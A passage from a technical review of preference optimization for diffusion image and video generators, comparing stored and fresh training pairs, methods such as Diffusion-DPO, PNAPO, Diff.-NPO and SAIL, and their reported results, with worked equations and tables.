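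Both images come from the model in training, so these pairs count as on-policy. But SDXL would rarely make the winner, a cartoon, from the plain prompt. Suppose it makes cartoons 1% of the time and realistic images 90% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, a margin of 3 raises the ratio of cartoons to realistic images from 1:90 to about 20:90. The loss on the pair is then only 0.05, but the model still makes more than four realistic images for every cartoon.

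A lower $\beta$ should help in principle, since the ratio then has to change more before the push fades. At $\beta = 0.5$, the same margin would give more than four cartoons for every realistic image. But in the experiment, Diffusion-DPO picked up only faint cartoon features at every $\beta$ the team tried, from 2,500 down to 50. The team acknowledges that the size or quality of the training set may be partly responsible. The 2026 version adds that lowering $\beta$ often damages image quality, because it also weakens the training signal.

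GPT-4o compared images generated from 100 new prompts and chose MaPO's over Diffusion-DPO's in more than 73% of the cartoon comparisons and almost all of the pixel art ones. MaPO's SFT term may again explain part of this result, but SFT alone also lost clearly to MaPO.

To train for safety, Hong and colleagues reversed the arrangement. The winners came from plain prompts, and the losers came from the same prompts with a request for sexual content added at the start. Even before this training, SDXL made images like the winners far more often than images like the losers. As with the pencil sketches, making the losers even rarer changes little in ordinary use. The change matters when a user asks for sexual images, so the team tested the models on prompts known to produce unsafe images. GPT-4o judged MaPO safer than Diffusion-DPO in 87% of comparisons.

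### Saving the starting noise

Preference datasets normally store only finished images, but Diffusion-DPO trains on noisy ones. The training program therefore creates noisy versions by mixing fresh random noise into the finished images. Even if the model made an image itself, it probably never passed through those noisy versions while making it.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, fix this by also storing the random noise from which each image started. Their method, PNAPO, works with rectified flow, the kind of flow matching that FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium use. A rectified-flow model travels from noise to image along a nearly straight path. If the program knows both ends, it can estimate any point between them:

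$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_T$$

Here $x_0$ is the image, $x_T$ is the starting noise, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The network should predict the velocity $x_T - x_0$, and the loss compares its error with the reference model's, as before.

Suppose one entry of an image's latent is 0.8 and started from noise of −0.4. Halfway along the path, its value was about 0.2, and the correct velocity is −1.2. If the program has lost the starting noise and draws a new value of 1.0, it trains the network at 0.9 with a target velocity of 0.2. Any preference signal then applies to a point the model didn't visit while generating this image.

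Lu and colleagues took 20,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, used the model being trained to generate two images for each, and ranked the images with HPSv2.1. They call the data off-policy, but the pairs start out on-policy as this report uses the term. The saved paths from noise to image go out of date as training proceeds, because the updated model would turn the same noise into a different image.

PNAPO also varies $\beta$. It uses a lower value for pairs with similar HPSv2.1 scores and reduces the value for all pairs late in training. The researchers tested the saved noise and the varying $\beta$ separately on FLUX.1-dev:

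| Training | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.95 | 30.50 | 1.175 | 6.299 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.97 | 30.84 | 1.185 | 6.307 |
| With saved noise | 23.06 | 31.08 | 1.201 | 6.394 |
| With varying $\beta$ | 23.00 | 30.96 | 1.197 | 6.368 |
| With both | 23.19 | 31.71 | 1.217 | 6.475 |

Saving the noise alone adds 0.24 to Diffusion-DPO's HPSv2.1 score, and varying $\beta$ alone adds 0.12. Doing both adds 0.87, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. Saving the noise therefore seems to help more when varying $\beta$ concentrates training on the clearer pairs, though it would take repeated runs to confirm an interaction this large.

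GenEval is the better check because HPSv2.1 also ranked the pairs. The full method raised the GenEval score of FLUX.1-dev from 0.65 to 0.69 and that of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from 0.68 to 0.73, while Diffusion-DPO added 0.01 to each. Ten people also compared images, and they preferred PNAPO's in 56% of comparisons on overall preference and 72% on visual appeal. With about 200 judgments, the 56% is too close to 50% to be strong evidence.

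Training FLUX.1-dev reportedly took about 35 GPU-hours, compared with 422 for Diffusion-DPO. Each training step takes the same amount of network computation whether the noise is saved or fresh, so the reduction must come mostly from taking fewer steps.

Storing the noise takes few resources, so any developer generating new pairs for a rectified-flow model might as well do it. But it doesn't help with pairs from other sources. The starting noise leads to the stored image only in the model that made the image, so Lu and colleagues can't train Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on FLUX's pairs. Photographs have no starting noise.

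### What other generators can add

A model can't learn from its own samples to make something that never appears in them. In the lighthouse example, suppose users like pixel art best. If the model makes 16 images for the prompt, the chance that at least one is pixel art is about 13%. Most groups would therefore produce a pair without pixel art, and training would favour the better photographic image or oil painting.

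Another generator can supply the pixel art. If the loser is one of the model's usual photographic images, the pair also compares a rare kind of image with a common one. A margin of 3 at $\beta = 1$ would change the balance from one piece of pixel art for every 78 photographic images to one for every four. This is a good argument for pairing off-policy winners with on-policy losers, as SPIN-Diffusion does. The argument assumes that the model can make pixel art at all, and that the network doesn't learn some easier difference between the two generators.

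Syn-Pic's results support both sides, since SDXL's own images provided most of the gain in prompt following but not the gain in visual quality.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* explains mathematically why better winners should help. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of winners and $\pi_l$ the distribution of losers. If winners and losers are drawn independently for each prompt, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is

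$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(x \mid c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\left(\frac{\pi_w(x \mid c)}{\pi_l(x \mid c)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The paper concludes that the quality of the winners limits how good the model can become, and its experiments on language models support this. Better winners consistently improved the results when the losers stayed the same, but changing the quality of the losers had little effect.

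Research on images has tested part of this. RealAlign's scores depended much more on the source of the winners than on that of the losers. But in Di3PO, the losers were essential to SDXL's spelling gains. So the text finding is not a reason to neglect the losers when the aim is to remove one particular fault.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs for language models

*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared off-policy and on-policy pairs directly, but only for text. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many language models. The on-policy pairs came from the model in training, which answered the same prompts. The preference model PairRM ranked both sets, so the labels followed the same standard.

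The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of responses to instructions. The last column shows how often PairRM ranked the untrained model's responses above the off-policy ones.

| Model | Before | After off-policy pairs | After on-policy pairs | Own responses preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
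| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |

Only Llama-3, the strongest model, gained more from its own responses. Phi-2 and Qwen got worse when they trained on their own. This makes sense if nearly all of a weak model's samples are poor, including the winners.

The best source of pairs can change between rounds of training. After Zephyr had trained on off-policy pairs, a second round of off-policy pairs raised its win rate from 20.8% to 23.8%, while a second round with on-policy pairs instead raised it to 33.3%. When both rounds used on-policy pairs, the win rate was only 19.2%. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples from outside to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality examples closer to the best it can do.

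Variety seems to matter separately from quality. The researchers also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 responses raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. In the second round, which followed training on UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 responses raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for UltraFeedback. A single stronger generator may therefore be a worse first source than a mixture. Syn-Pic's use of four generators fits this, but no experiment on Syn-Pic separated variety from quality.

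The last column of the table gives a simple test for choosing the source. If the preference model usually ranks the model's own responses higher than the off-policy ones, the developer should train on the model's own responses, and otherwise on the off-policy ones. The test gave the right choice for all four models in the first round. It failed for Zephyr after a round of on-policy training, when Zephyr's own responses won 58% of comparisons but off-policy pairs still helped more.

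None of the image experiments described so far tests this two-stage pattern, and the direct comparisons of offline and online pairs that come next address only part of it. A developer could easily try the test on images by generating a new one for each prompt in Pick-a-Pic and having people or a reward model compare it with the stored ones.

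## Fresh pairs from the model in training

Stored pairs become outdated as the model changes. Online training avoids this by repeatedly creating new ones. In each round, the current model generates several images per prompt, a judge scores them, and the model trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring images as a pair.

The example recipe in VeRL-Omni trains Qwen-Image to write text correctly. It samples 16 images per prompt, with 35 denoising steps each, and uses the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B to read the text in them. The run takes 300 updates on four GPUs. Both images in a pair get the same noise at the same time step, so chance differences in noise are less likely to determine which one has the lower error.

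The recipe depends on the 16 images differing in quality. If all of them spell the text correctly, their scores tie, and the choice of winner is arbitrary. The library checks that the winner's score isn't lower than the loser's, but a tie passes that check. Ties should become more common as the model improves, so a developer should probably drop tied pairs.

### Every update or once a round

Refreshing the pairs at every update keeps them closest to the model's current output, while refreshing them once a round gives people time to label them. The developer also has to decide whether and when to replace the reference model. VeRL-Omni keeps it frozen while the pairs change. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025), a study of generators that build an image piece by piece, replaces both the pairs and the reference model after each round. *HarmoniDPO* (Peng and Zhang, 2026), which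 presents a method for adding sound to video, describes making new pairs at every iteration but replacing the reference model only after each pass through the training inputs.

Replacing the reference model loosens the hold of the original one. Suppose the reward $r$ for each image never changes and every round reaches DPO's ideal solution. Each round then multiplies an image's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, before rescaling, so after $K$ rounds

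$$\pi_K(x \mid c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\,\exp\big(K\,r(c, x)/\beta\big)$$

If the reference model is updated after each round, ten rounds at $\beta = 1000$ would end where a single round at $\beta = 100$ does. Updating the reference lets the model keep improving, but it also amplifies any error in the reward. With a frozen reference, extra rounds only bring the model closer to the same ideal solution. Real rounds stop well short of the ideal, so the two approaches differ less in practice.

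### Stored and fresh pairs on Stable Diffusion 1.5

*Towards General Preference Alignment*, published in May 2026, provides the most direct comparison for images. Its offline runs used Pick-a-Pic's stored images and user choices. For the online runs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated eight images for each Pick-a-Pic prompt, and five models scored them: PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. The images with the best and worst average ranks across the five models formed the pair for that prompt.

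These are the win rates over the untuned model on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts. Diff.-NPO is the paper's own online method.

| Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, offline | 73.3% | 69.8% | 57.1% | 61.7% | 63.4% |
| DPO, online | 77.4% | 82.5% | 60.0% | 81.0% | 73.4% |
| SFT, offline | 73.4% | 80.7% | 56.3% | 74.9% | 71.7% |
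| SFT, online | 40.4% | 46.6% | 55.0% | 53.2% | 59.3% |
| Diff.-NPO | 81.6% | 84.6% | 60.3% | 85.1% | 80.8% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO on every measure, but the two differed in the source of the rankings as well as in the images. The app's users ranked the offline pairs, while five models ranked the online pairs. The same five models also scored the results, which gave online DPO an advantage.

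The sizes of the gaps suggest that the labeller matters. PickScore learned from choices by users of the same app, so of the five it should be the kindest to the offline model. By that measure, online DPO leads by only 4.1 points, compared with 12.7 by HPSv2 and 19.3 by ImageReward. If fresh images were the whole explanation, the lead should not shrink so much on the one measure that shares a source with the offline labels. (The lead by CLIP is also small, but CLIP showed little improvement from any of the methods.)

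The researchers conclude that fresh pairs match the model's own output better. That is plausible, but the experiment also changed the labeller, so it can't separate the two effects. A fairer test would have Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate all its images before training, with the same five models ranking them. Those pairs would differ from the online ones only by becoming outdated as the model trains.

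The SFT results complicate the case for fresh images. SFT on Pick-a-Pic's stored winners beat offline DPO on four of the five measures and came within about 2 to 6 points of online DPO. The paper says offline SFT still does worse than preference optimization, which is true of the online methods but not of offline DPO. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can evidently learn a lot from the stored winners, but offline DPO uses them poorly.

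SFT on fresh winners did much worse, scoring below the untuned model on PickScore and HPSv2. On SDXL, its average win rate over the untuned model was only 43%. The researchers blame the sampling, which used just 10 denoising steps to save time and often produced poor images. SFT trains the model to copy those images, including their flaws. In DPO, the winner and loser share many of the flaws, so their effects largely cancel out.

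These results suggest trying SFT on the stored winners followed by online DPO, a combination the paper doesn't test. This would resemble the order that worked best for Zephyr, which was training on outside responses first and then on the model's own.

### A game against the previous version

The paper's own method, Diffusion Nash Preference Optimization (Diff.-NPO), is based on an objection to scoring every image. Suppose users fall into three equal groups. The first ranks watercolours above photographs above cartoons, the second photographs above cartoons above watercolours, and the third cartoons above watercolours above photographs. Then two-thirds of users prefer watercolours to photographs, two-thirds prefer photographs to cartoons, and two-thirds prefer cartoons to watercolours. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the Bradley-Terry model would give all three styles the same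 score.

A game between two versions of the generator, $p$ and $p'$, doesn't need scores. The payoff to $p$ is

$$J(p, p') = P(p \succ p') - \tau\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\text{KL}(p'\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is how often an image from $p$ beats one from $p'$. KL measures how far a version has moved from the reference model, and $\tau$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. At a Nash equilibrium, neither version can gain by changing. With a very small penalty, the equilibrium in the example is an equal mix of the three styles, because a generator that made only watercolours would lose two-thirds of the time to one that made only cartoons.

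Diff.-NPO approaches the equilibrium by playing the model against its previous version $p_k$ and taking limited steps. The ideal next version is

$$p_{k+1}(x \mid c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)^{\gamma}\; p_k(x \mid c)^{1-\gamma}\; \exp\big(P(x \succ p_k \mid c)/\eta\big), \qquad \gamma = \tau/\eta$$

Here $P(x \succ p_k \mid c)$ is the chance that image $x$ beats a random image from the previous version, and $\eta$ limits the size of the step. Calculating that chance exactly would take too many samples, so the program trains on the best and worst of the eight images with a logistic loss:

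$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[\gamma\,(s^w - s^l) + (1-\gamma)\,(s_k^w - s_k^l)\big]\Big)$$

As before, $s$ is the change in denoising error relative to the original reference model, and $s_k$ is the change relative to the previous version. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives ordinary online DPO, and setting it to 0 gives pure self-play. The main experiments use $\gamma$ = ½. Diff.-NPO uses the model's own images for both winners and losers, whereas SPIN-Diffusion takes its winners from a fixed collection.

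On SDXL with PartiPrompts, Diff.-NPO raised the average win rate over the untuned model from 72.0% with online DPO to 77.0%. On CLIP score alone, Diff.-NPO won only 45.8% of comparisons, so it may have improved the images' looks partly by matching the prompt less closely.

It's doubtful that handling cycles explains the gains. Averaging the ranks estimates how often an image beats the model's other samples, as the theory requires, but no experiment tests whether the preferences contain cycles or whether Diff.-NPO handles them better.

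Much of the improvement could come from a weaker constraint to stay close to the reference model. When the previous version is almost identical to the current one, $s_k$ is close to zero, and the margin is only $\gamma$ times what it would be in DPO. If the DPO margin is 3, the push is 0.047. At $\gamma = ½$, the margin is 1.5 and the push is 0.18, the same as with half the $\beta$. Both methods used a $\beta$ of 5000, so running online DPO at 2500 would be a useful control.

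One result doesn't fit this explanation well. Lowering $\gamma$ from 1 to 8/9 should have about the same effect as lowering $\beta$ by a ninth, yet it raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's ImageReward score from 0.69 to 0.80. That increase is more than half of the gain at $\gamma = ½$. Repeated runs would show whether it is real.

### Half-online pairs

A program can also pair a fresh sample with a stored one. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-APO*, call this "half-online" training and use it on Wan2.2, a model that turns a picture and a caption into a video. Their 30,000 labelled videos include 18,000 good ones, which match their captions and have no deformities, and 12,000 bad ones, which don't match. For each stored video, the current model generates a new one from the same inputs. The new video is the loser if the stored one is good and the winner if the stored one is bad, so nobody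 has to rank the pair.

The good videos serve the same purpose as the training images in SPIN-Diffusion, and the labels on pairs with good videos become less reliable as the model's samples approach those videos in quality. The labels on pairs with bad videos should become more reliable, because a better model is less likely to produce something worse than the stored video.

Using both kinds also weakens the shortcut that can arise when every winner comes from one source. If the good and bad stored videos share a trait that marks them as stored, that trait would predict the winner in only 60% of pairs here.

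After 300 updates, people compared the new model with the one from before this stage on 256 cases. They preferred the new model in 86 and the old one in 22, and called the other 148 ties. The share of videos with visible distortions stayed at 7.5%. The model clearly got better at following instructions. But the researchers didn't train another copy for 300 updates on ordinary online or offline pairs, so the improvement may not be due to the mixture itself.

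Half-online training was the second of three stages, each of which started with a new reference model and kept it frozen. In the first stage, a ranking model compared two fresh videos for each input, and distortions fell from 14.0% to 7.5%. The third stage used 50,000 stored pairs with human labels and reduced distortions to 5.0%. Zhu and colleagues take this gain as evidence that people notice faults the ranking model misses. The stages ran in only one order, so the results don't show whether fresh pairs should come first.

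Even the online stage relied heavily on human labels. Its ranking models were trained on 72,000 human-labelled pairs, plus 10,000 pairs that included an artificially slowed video. The slowed videos were included because a generator can avoid distortions by producing very little motion, and a ranking model that judges only distortions would favour nearly still videos.

### Why repeated DPO can become unstable

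Fresh pairs don't stop a model from deteriorating. In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) saw this happen with diffusion models that generate robot movements instead of images. They used Diffusion-DPO in rounds as a baseline for their own method. In each round, the current model produced new movements, and the previous round's model served as the reference. Training was unstable because the model could lower the loss by getting worse at denoising the losers without getting better at denoising the winners.

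A single run of Diffusion-DPO has the same weakness, but changing the reference model every round can make it worse. The winner's error can't fall below zero, while the loser's can rise without limit. Suppose a round at $\beta = 1000$ reaches a margin of 3 entirely by raising the loser's error from 0.120 to 0.123. If the reference model stays frozen, the push has faded by this point. If the developer replaces it with the newly trained model, the margin returns to zero and the push to 0.5. Ten such rounds could raise the loser's error to 0.150.

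A network that denoises the losing image in a fresh pair badly will probably denoise the winning one badly too, because both come from the same model and may look much alike, especially at high noise. The next samples are then worse, but the judge still picks a best and a worst among them, so a ranking within one batch doesn't show that the whole batch has declined.

Rho and colleagues limited how much the loser's error could help:

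$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[-s^w + \min(s^l, \kappa)\big]\Big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,h\big(\max(s^l - \kappa, 0)\big)$$

The cap $\kappa$ is 0.02, and $\lambda$ is 1. Beyond the cap, a further rise in the loser's error no longer improves the first term, and the second term penalizes it. The function $h$ grows slowly for small excesses over the cap and in proportion for larger ones. Xian and colleagues' cap has no such penalty.

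With the $\beta$ of 1 used here, the loser can add at most 0.02 to the margin. Once the loser's term reaches this cap, only the winner's term can still lower the loss, so training becomes close to SFT on the winners. The researchers say training became much more stable, but the cap may not be the only reason, because they also limited the size of the gradients, averaged the model's weights over time and kept some samples from earlier rounds.

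Another remedy is to add an explicit SFT term. *Reg-DPO* (2025) does this for video and adjusts the term's weight during training. Diff.-NPO instead keeps the original reference model in the loss, which limits the total drift even though the previous version of the model keeps changing.

### What developers report doing

Technical reports on recent image generators mostly describe sampling a batch of images from the model and labelling them before training, without refreshing the pairs at every update. In the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the model makes several images per prompt from different random seeds, and annotators pick the best and worst. They can also mark the whole group as unsatisfactory. Some prompts come with a reference image, which can serve as the winner. If the generated images differ greatly from it, annotators mark the worst one as the loser.

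The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes generating six images per prompt and having annotators score each from 1 to 5. Images scoring 4 or 5 become winners, those scoring 1 or 2 become losers, and those scoring 3 are dropped. Six bad images therefore produce no pair, whereas a loop that always keeps the best and worst would still train on a pair from them. Absolute scores would also show whether the samples were getting worse overall, which rankings within a batch can't.

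The LongCat-Image developers also tried several rounds of DPO, skipping examples whose gradients they took as a sign of bad data. Skipping them should remove some wrong labels, which have the strongest effect late in training, but like down-weighting, it may also remove sincere minority choices.

*NextStep-1* (2025), a report on a generator that builds images piece by piece, describes a fully automatic version. ImageReward scores 16 images, and the program randomly picks a winner from the top four and a loser from the other 12. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average gap between winner and loser is 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 3.5 between the best and worst of 16. The pairs are less clear-cut, but they depend less on the highest-scoring image, which ImageReward is most likely to have overrated.

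*Z-Image* (2025) limits DPO to qualities that can be checked, such as whether the text in an image is correct. Vision-language models propose the pairs in bulk, and people also take part. The paper reports that collecting good pairs for style and beauty was too slow and needed too much expert labour. None of these four reports compares its procedure with the others in a controlled way, so they are better evidence of what is practical than of what works best.

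### The cost of fresh samples

Generating the images takes far more computation than training on them. VeRL-Omni's recipe generates 16 images at 35 steps each to make one pair, which takes 560 passes through the network. Training on that pair at one time step takes the equivalent of about eight forward passes, if a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward one. Generation therefore takes about 70 times as much computation as the update. For Diff.-NPO, which generates eight images at 10 steps each, the ratio is about 10. Using guidance during sampling would double both ratios.

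Diff.-NPO trains on 2,048 pairs per update and generates 16,384 images to get them. Fourteen updates use about as many images as the whole of Syn-Pic. A developer with stored pairs generates or downloads them once and can reuse each pair at many time steps. Zhu and colleagues recover part of this advantage by training on five time steps for each fresh pair. Their full pipeline still took about 64,000 GPU hours, or two weeks on the 192 GPUs they used, though this includes the offline stages and a later stage that made the model faster.

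Making more images per prompt gives clearer pairs, but with diminishing returns. If image scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of two images differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, those of eight by 2.8 and those of 16 by 3.5. Going from eight images to 16 doubles the compute needed for sampling but widens the gap by about a quarter.

Human labels cost far more than labels from a reward model. At 5 cents a choice, the 2,048 labels for one update would cost about $100, so 300 updates would cost about $30,000, and training would have to wait for the annotators each time. Human labelling therefore suits training that collects new pairs in occasional rounds. Loops that refresh the pairs at every update use automatic judges, whose biases then shape every new batch.

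Group-based reinforcement learning uses the same kind of samples without forming pairs. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the program scores a group of images for one prompt and gives each image an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

GRPO makes images with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. All 16 images in a group can therefore contribute, whereas online DPO discards 14 of them. However, GRPO depends on the sizes of the scores, while online DPO needs only their order to choose a pair. The usual versions of GRPO for diffusion models also need the probability of each denoising step that produced the image. Online DPO needs only the finished images, so VeRL-Omni can use the same loss for stored pairs.

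## SAIL: the model ranks its own images

Each round of fresh pairs needs a judge. *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model being trained. The model first learns from 50,000 human-labelled pairs, then generates new images, ranks them and trains on its own rankings. *DeDPO* also tried self-training labels, but *SAIL* makes new ones every round. *Spread Preference Annotation* (2024) had already used a similar loop for language models.

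### From denoising error to a ranking

SAIL ranks new images by the model's implicit reward. If training has improved the model's denoising more on one image than on another, the first probably has more in common with the winners:

$$r(c, x) \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\bar{s}(x, c), \qquad P(x^A \succ x^B \mid c) = \sigma\Big(-\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\bar{s}(x^A, c) - \bar{s}(x^B, c)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the change in denoising error $s$ averaged over random draws of time step and noise. SAIL uses 10 draws and sets $\beta$ to 5000. The image with a probability above 50% wins.

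In an invented example with four draws, the reference model's error on image A in the first draw is 0.1020 and the current model's is 0.1010, so $s$ is −0.0010.

| Draw | $s$ on image A | $s$ on image B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.0010 | −0.0002 | −0.0008 |
| 2 | −0.0004 | −0.0009 | +0.0005 |
| 3 | −0.0012 | −0.0003 | −0.0009 |
| 4 | +0.0002 | −0.0002 | +0.0004 |
| Average | −0.0006 | −0.0004 | −0.0002 |

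Multiplying −0.0002 by −2500 gives a margin of 0.5, so A wins with 62% probability. But two of the four draws favoured B, and without the third draw B would have won.

### One round of SAIL

The starting set is a random 50,000 pairs from version 2 of Pick-a-Pic. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO on these pairs produces the first judge, which the paper calls iteration 0. Each later round has four steps:

1. The current model generates eight images for each new prompt.
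2. The program ranks them by implicit reward and keeps the best and worst as a pair.
3. It mixes these pairs with human-labelled ones from the starting set.
4. The model trains on the mixture with Diffusion-DPO, using its own weights from the start of the round as the reference model.

Ranking and training therefore use different reference models. The paper's notation is inconsistent, but the ranking must use the original, untuned model as its reference. If it used the model from iteration 0, the current model and the reference would be identical in the first round, and every image would score zero.

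Stable Diffusion 1.5 went through three rounds, with 10,000, 20,000 and 20,000 prompts, and SDXL went through the first two. Ranking the images takes less computation than generating them. Scoring eight images takes 160 network passes (10 draws per image with each of two models), while generating them with Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes 400, or 800 with guidance.

The paper sets the "mix ratio" of human to generated pairs at 0.25, which could mean one human pair for every four generated ones. But in the algorithm, the mixing number is the share of generated pairs, so three-quarters of the pairs would be human-labelled, and SAIL would mostly be further training on them.

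### Results by round

These are average scores on Pick-a-Pic's 500 validation prompts. The Diffusion-DPO models trained on the full dataset.

| | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor | HPSv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **SD 1.5**, untuned | 20.62 | −0.01 | 5.38 | 26.21 |
| Diffusion-DPO, all pairs | 21.07 | 0.21 | 5.48 | 26.57 |
| SAIL, human pairs only | 20.80 | 0.07 | 5.42 | 26.38 |
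| SAIL, round 1 | 20.89 | 0.11 | 5.46 | 26.49 |
| SAIL, round 2 | 20.95 | 0.17 | 5.47 | 26.65 |
| SAIL, round 3 | 21.00 | 0.23 | 5.49 | 26.75 |
| **SDXL**, untuned | 22.13 | 0.69 | 6.04 | 26.80 |
| Diffusion-DPO, all pairs | 22.59 | 0.93 | 6.02 | 27.27 |
| SAIL, human pairs only | 22.40 | 0.87 | 6.04 | 27.08 |
| SAIL, round 1 | 22.53 | 0.94 | 6.08 | 27.21 |
| SAIL, round 2 | 22.51 | 0.98 | 6.16 | 27.32 |

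He and colleagues write that SAIL surpasses Diffusion-DPO trained on all the pairs, and it does on three of the four measures. The exception is PickScore, which was trained on the same users' choices. On SDXL, the 50,000 human pairs alone account for 71% of SAIL's final gain in PickScore and 61% of its gain in ImageReward. Another baseline on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the step-by-step method of Liang and colleagues, scored higher than SAIL on PickScore and the aesthetic predictor, the same on HPSv2 and lower on ImageReward.

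The gains may not continue for long. In the last round reported, Stable Diffusion 1.5's ImageReward score on PartiPrompts fell from 0.320 to 0.307 and its PickScore from 21.62 to 21.61, though its HPSv2 and aesthetic scores still rose.

The paper's comparison of self-ranking with an external model is a weak test because that model, an aesthetic predictor, ignores the prompt. After one round, self-ranking scored 0.114 on ImageReward and 26.49 on HPSv2, while ranking the generated images with the aesthetic predictor gave 0.094 and 26.35. A comparison with PickScore or a vote among several reward models would have been a harder test.

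It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the self-made labels. Each round adds training and replaces the reference model, and either could help by itself. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic and updated the reference model regularly, with a limit on how far it could drift. This raised the average win rate over the untuned model from 69.4% to 76.8% without any new pairs. A useful control for SAIL would be to run the same rounds on the 50,000 human pairs alone, still replacing the reference model each time.

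### Removing the human pairs

He and colleagues removed the human pairs from the second round on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After round 1 | 20.89 | 0.114 | 26.49 |
| Round 2, with human pairs | 20.95 | 0.173 | 26.65 |
| Round 2, without human pairs | 20.86 | 0.156 | 26.55 |

Without the human pairs, the model scored lower, which the SAIL paper calls a significant performance drop, but only PickScore fell below its level after round 1. More worryingly, the paper reports that images from different random seeds became similar, reward scores inflated to above 90%, and the judge's accuracy declined "measurably". The main text gives no figures for accuracy or diversity.

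The ablation removes human pairs from one round only. The model had already learned from them at the start, so the experiment can't show what self-ranking would do without any human choices.

Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, come closer to testing that. Their method, SOLACE, adds noise to the model's own images and rewards the model for estimating that noise accurately. It uses no preference data and trains with GRPO instead of pairs. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval rose from 0.65 to 0.71 and the accuracy of text in images from 0.61 to 0.67. Scores from two reward models for human preference barely changed (PickScore from 22.34 to 22.41, HPSv2.1 from 0.279 to 0.278). However, the 40 participants in a user study favoured SOLACE's images over the untuned model's for realism and prompt match, so the reward models may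 understate the benefit. Kim and Cho still list the weak link to human preference as a limitation.

SOLACE also shows that a reward based on denoising error can push a model toward blank or textureless images, because noise is easy to estimate on a plain background. This happened when Kim and Cho trained on too many of the time steps, or generated the candidates without guidance. SAIL should be less prone to this failure because it subtracts the original model's error, which is also low on blank images.

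### How mistakes and confidence grow

The mathematics of DPO shows what a round of self-labelling would do without human pairs. The implicit reward is $\beta \log(p_k/p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the original model and $p_k$ the current one. Suppose the labels follow this reward in Bradley-Terry proportions and training reaches DPO's ideal solution, with $p_k$ as the reference model. The next model is then

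$$p_{k+1} \propto p_k \exp\!\left(\log\frac{p_k}{p_0}\right) = \frac{p_k^2}{p_0}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{p_{k+1}}{p_0} = 2\log\frac{p_k}{p_0} + \text{constant}$$

Every difference between the current model and the original doubles each round, whether it came from a real preference or a careless click in the starting set. Over three rounds, the margin between images A and B would go from 0.5 to 1, 2 and then 4, raising the judge's confidence in A from 62% to 98% even though nobody had looked at the images in the meantime. The range of outputs would also shrink. If the human pairs had moved watercolours from 50% to 60% of the model's images for a prompt, the next three rounds would take them to 69%, 84% and 96%.

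Actual training rounds don't go that far. But SAIL treats every probability above 50% as a definite win, so a 51% judgment counts as much as a 99% one. This pushes the model further than labels assigned in proportion to the probabilities would.

SAIL mixes in human pairs to guard against this drift. If the model moves away from a human choice, Diffusion-DPO gives that pair more weight in the update. But the images in the human pairs come from older generators, so these pairs can correct a mistake only if it also affects how the model treats those images. They may not correct a growing preference for a strange texture that appears only in the model's own samples. Some of the human labels are also wrong, and these errors return in every round.

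Choosing the best and worst of eight images makes this problem worse, because a bias in the judge also has the most effect at the extremes.

### Noise in close calls

The same rule helps against random noise. Wang and colleagues define an image's score as an average over all time steps and noise, which a program can only estimate from a sample. In the example with images A and B, the difference varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of about 0.00075. If the true difference is 0.0002 in A's favour, a single draw ranks A first 60% of the time. Averaging ten draws raises this to 80%, and reaching 95% would take nearly 40.

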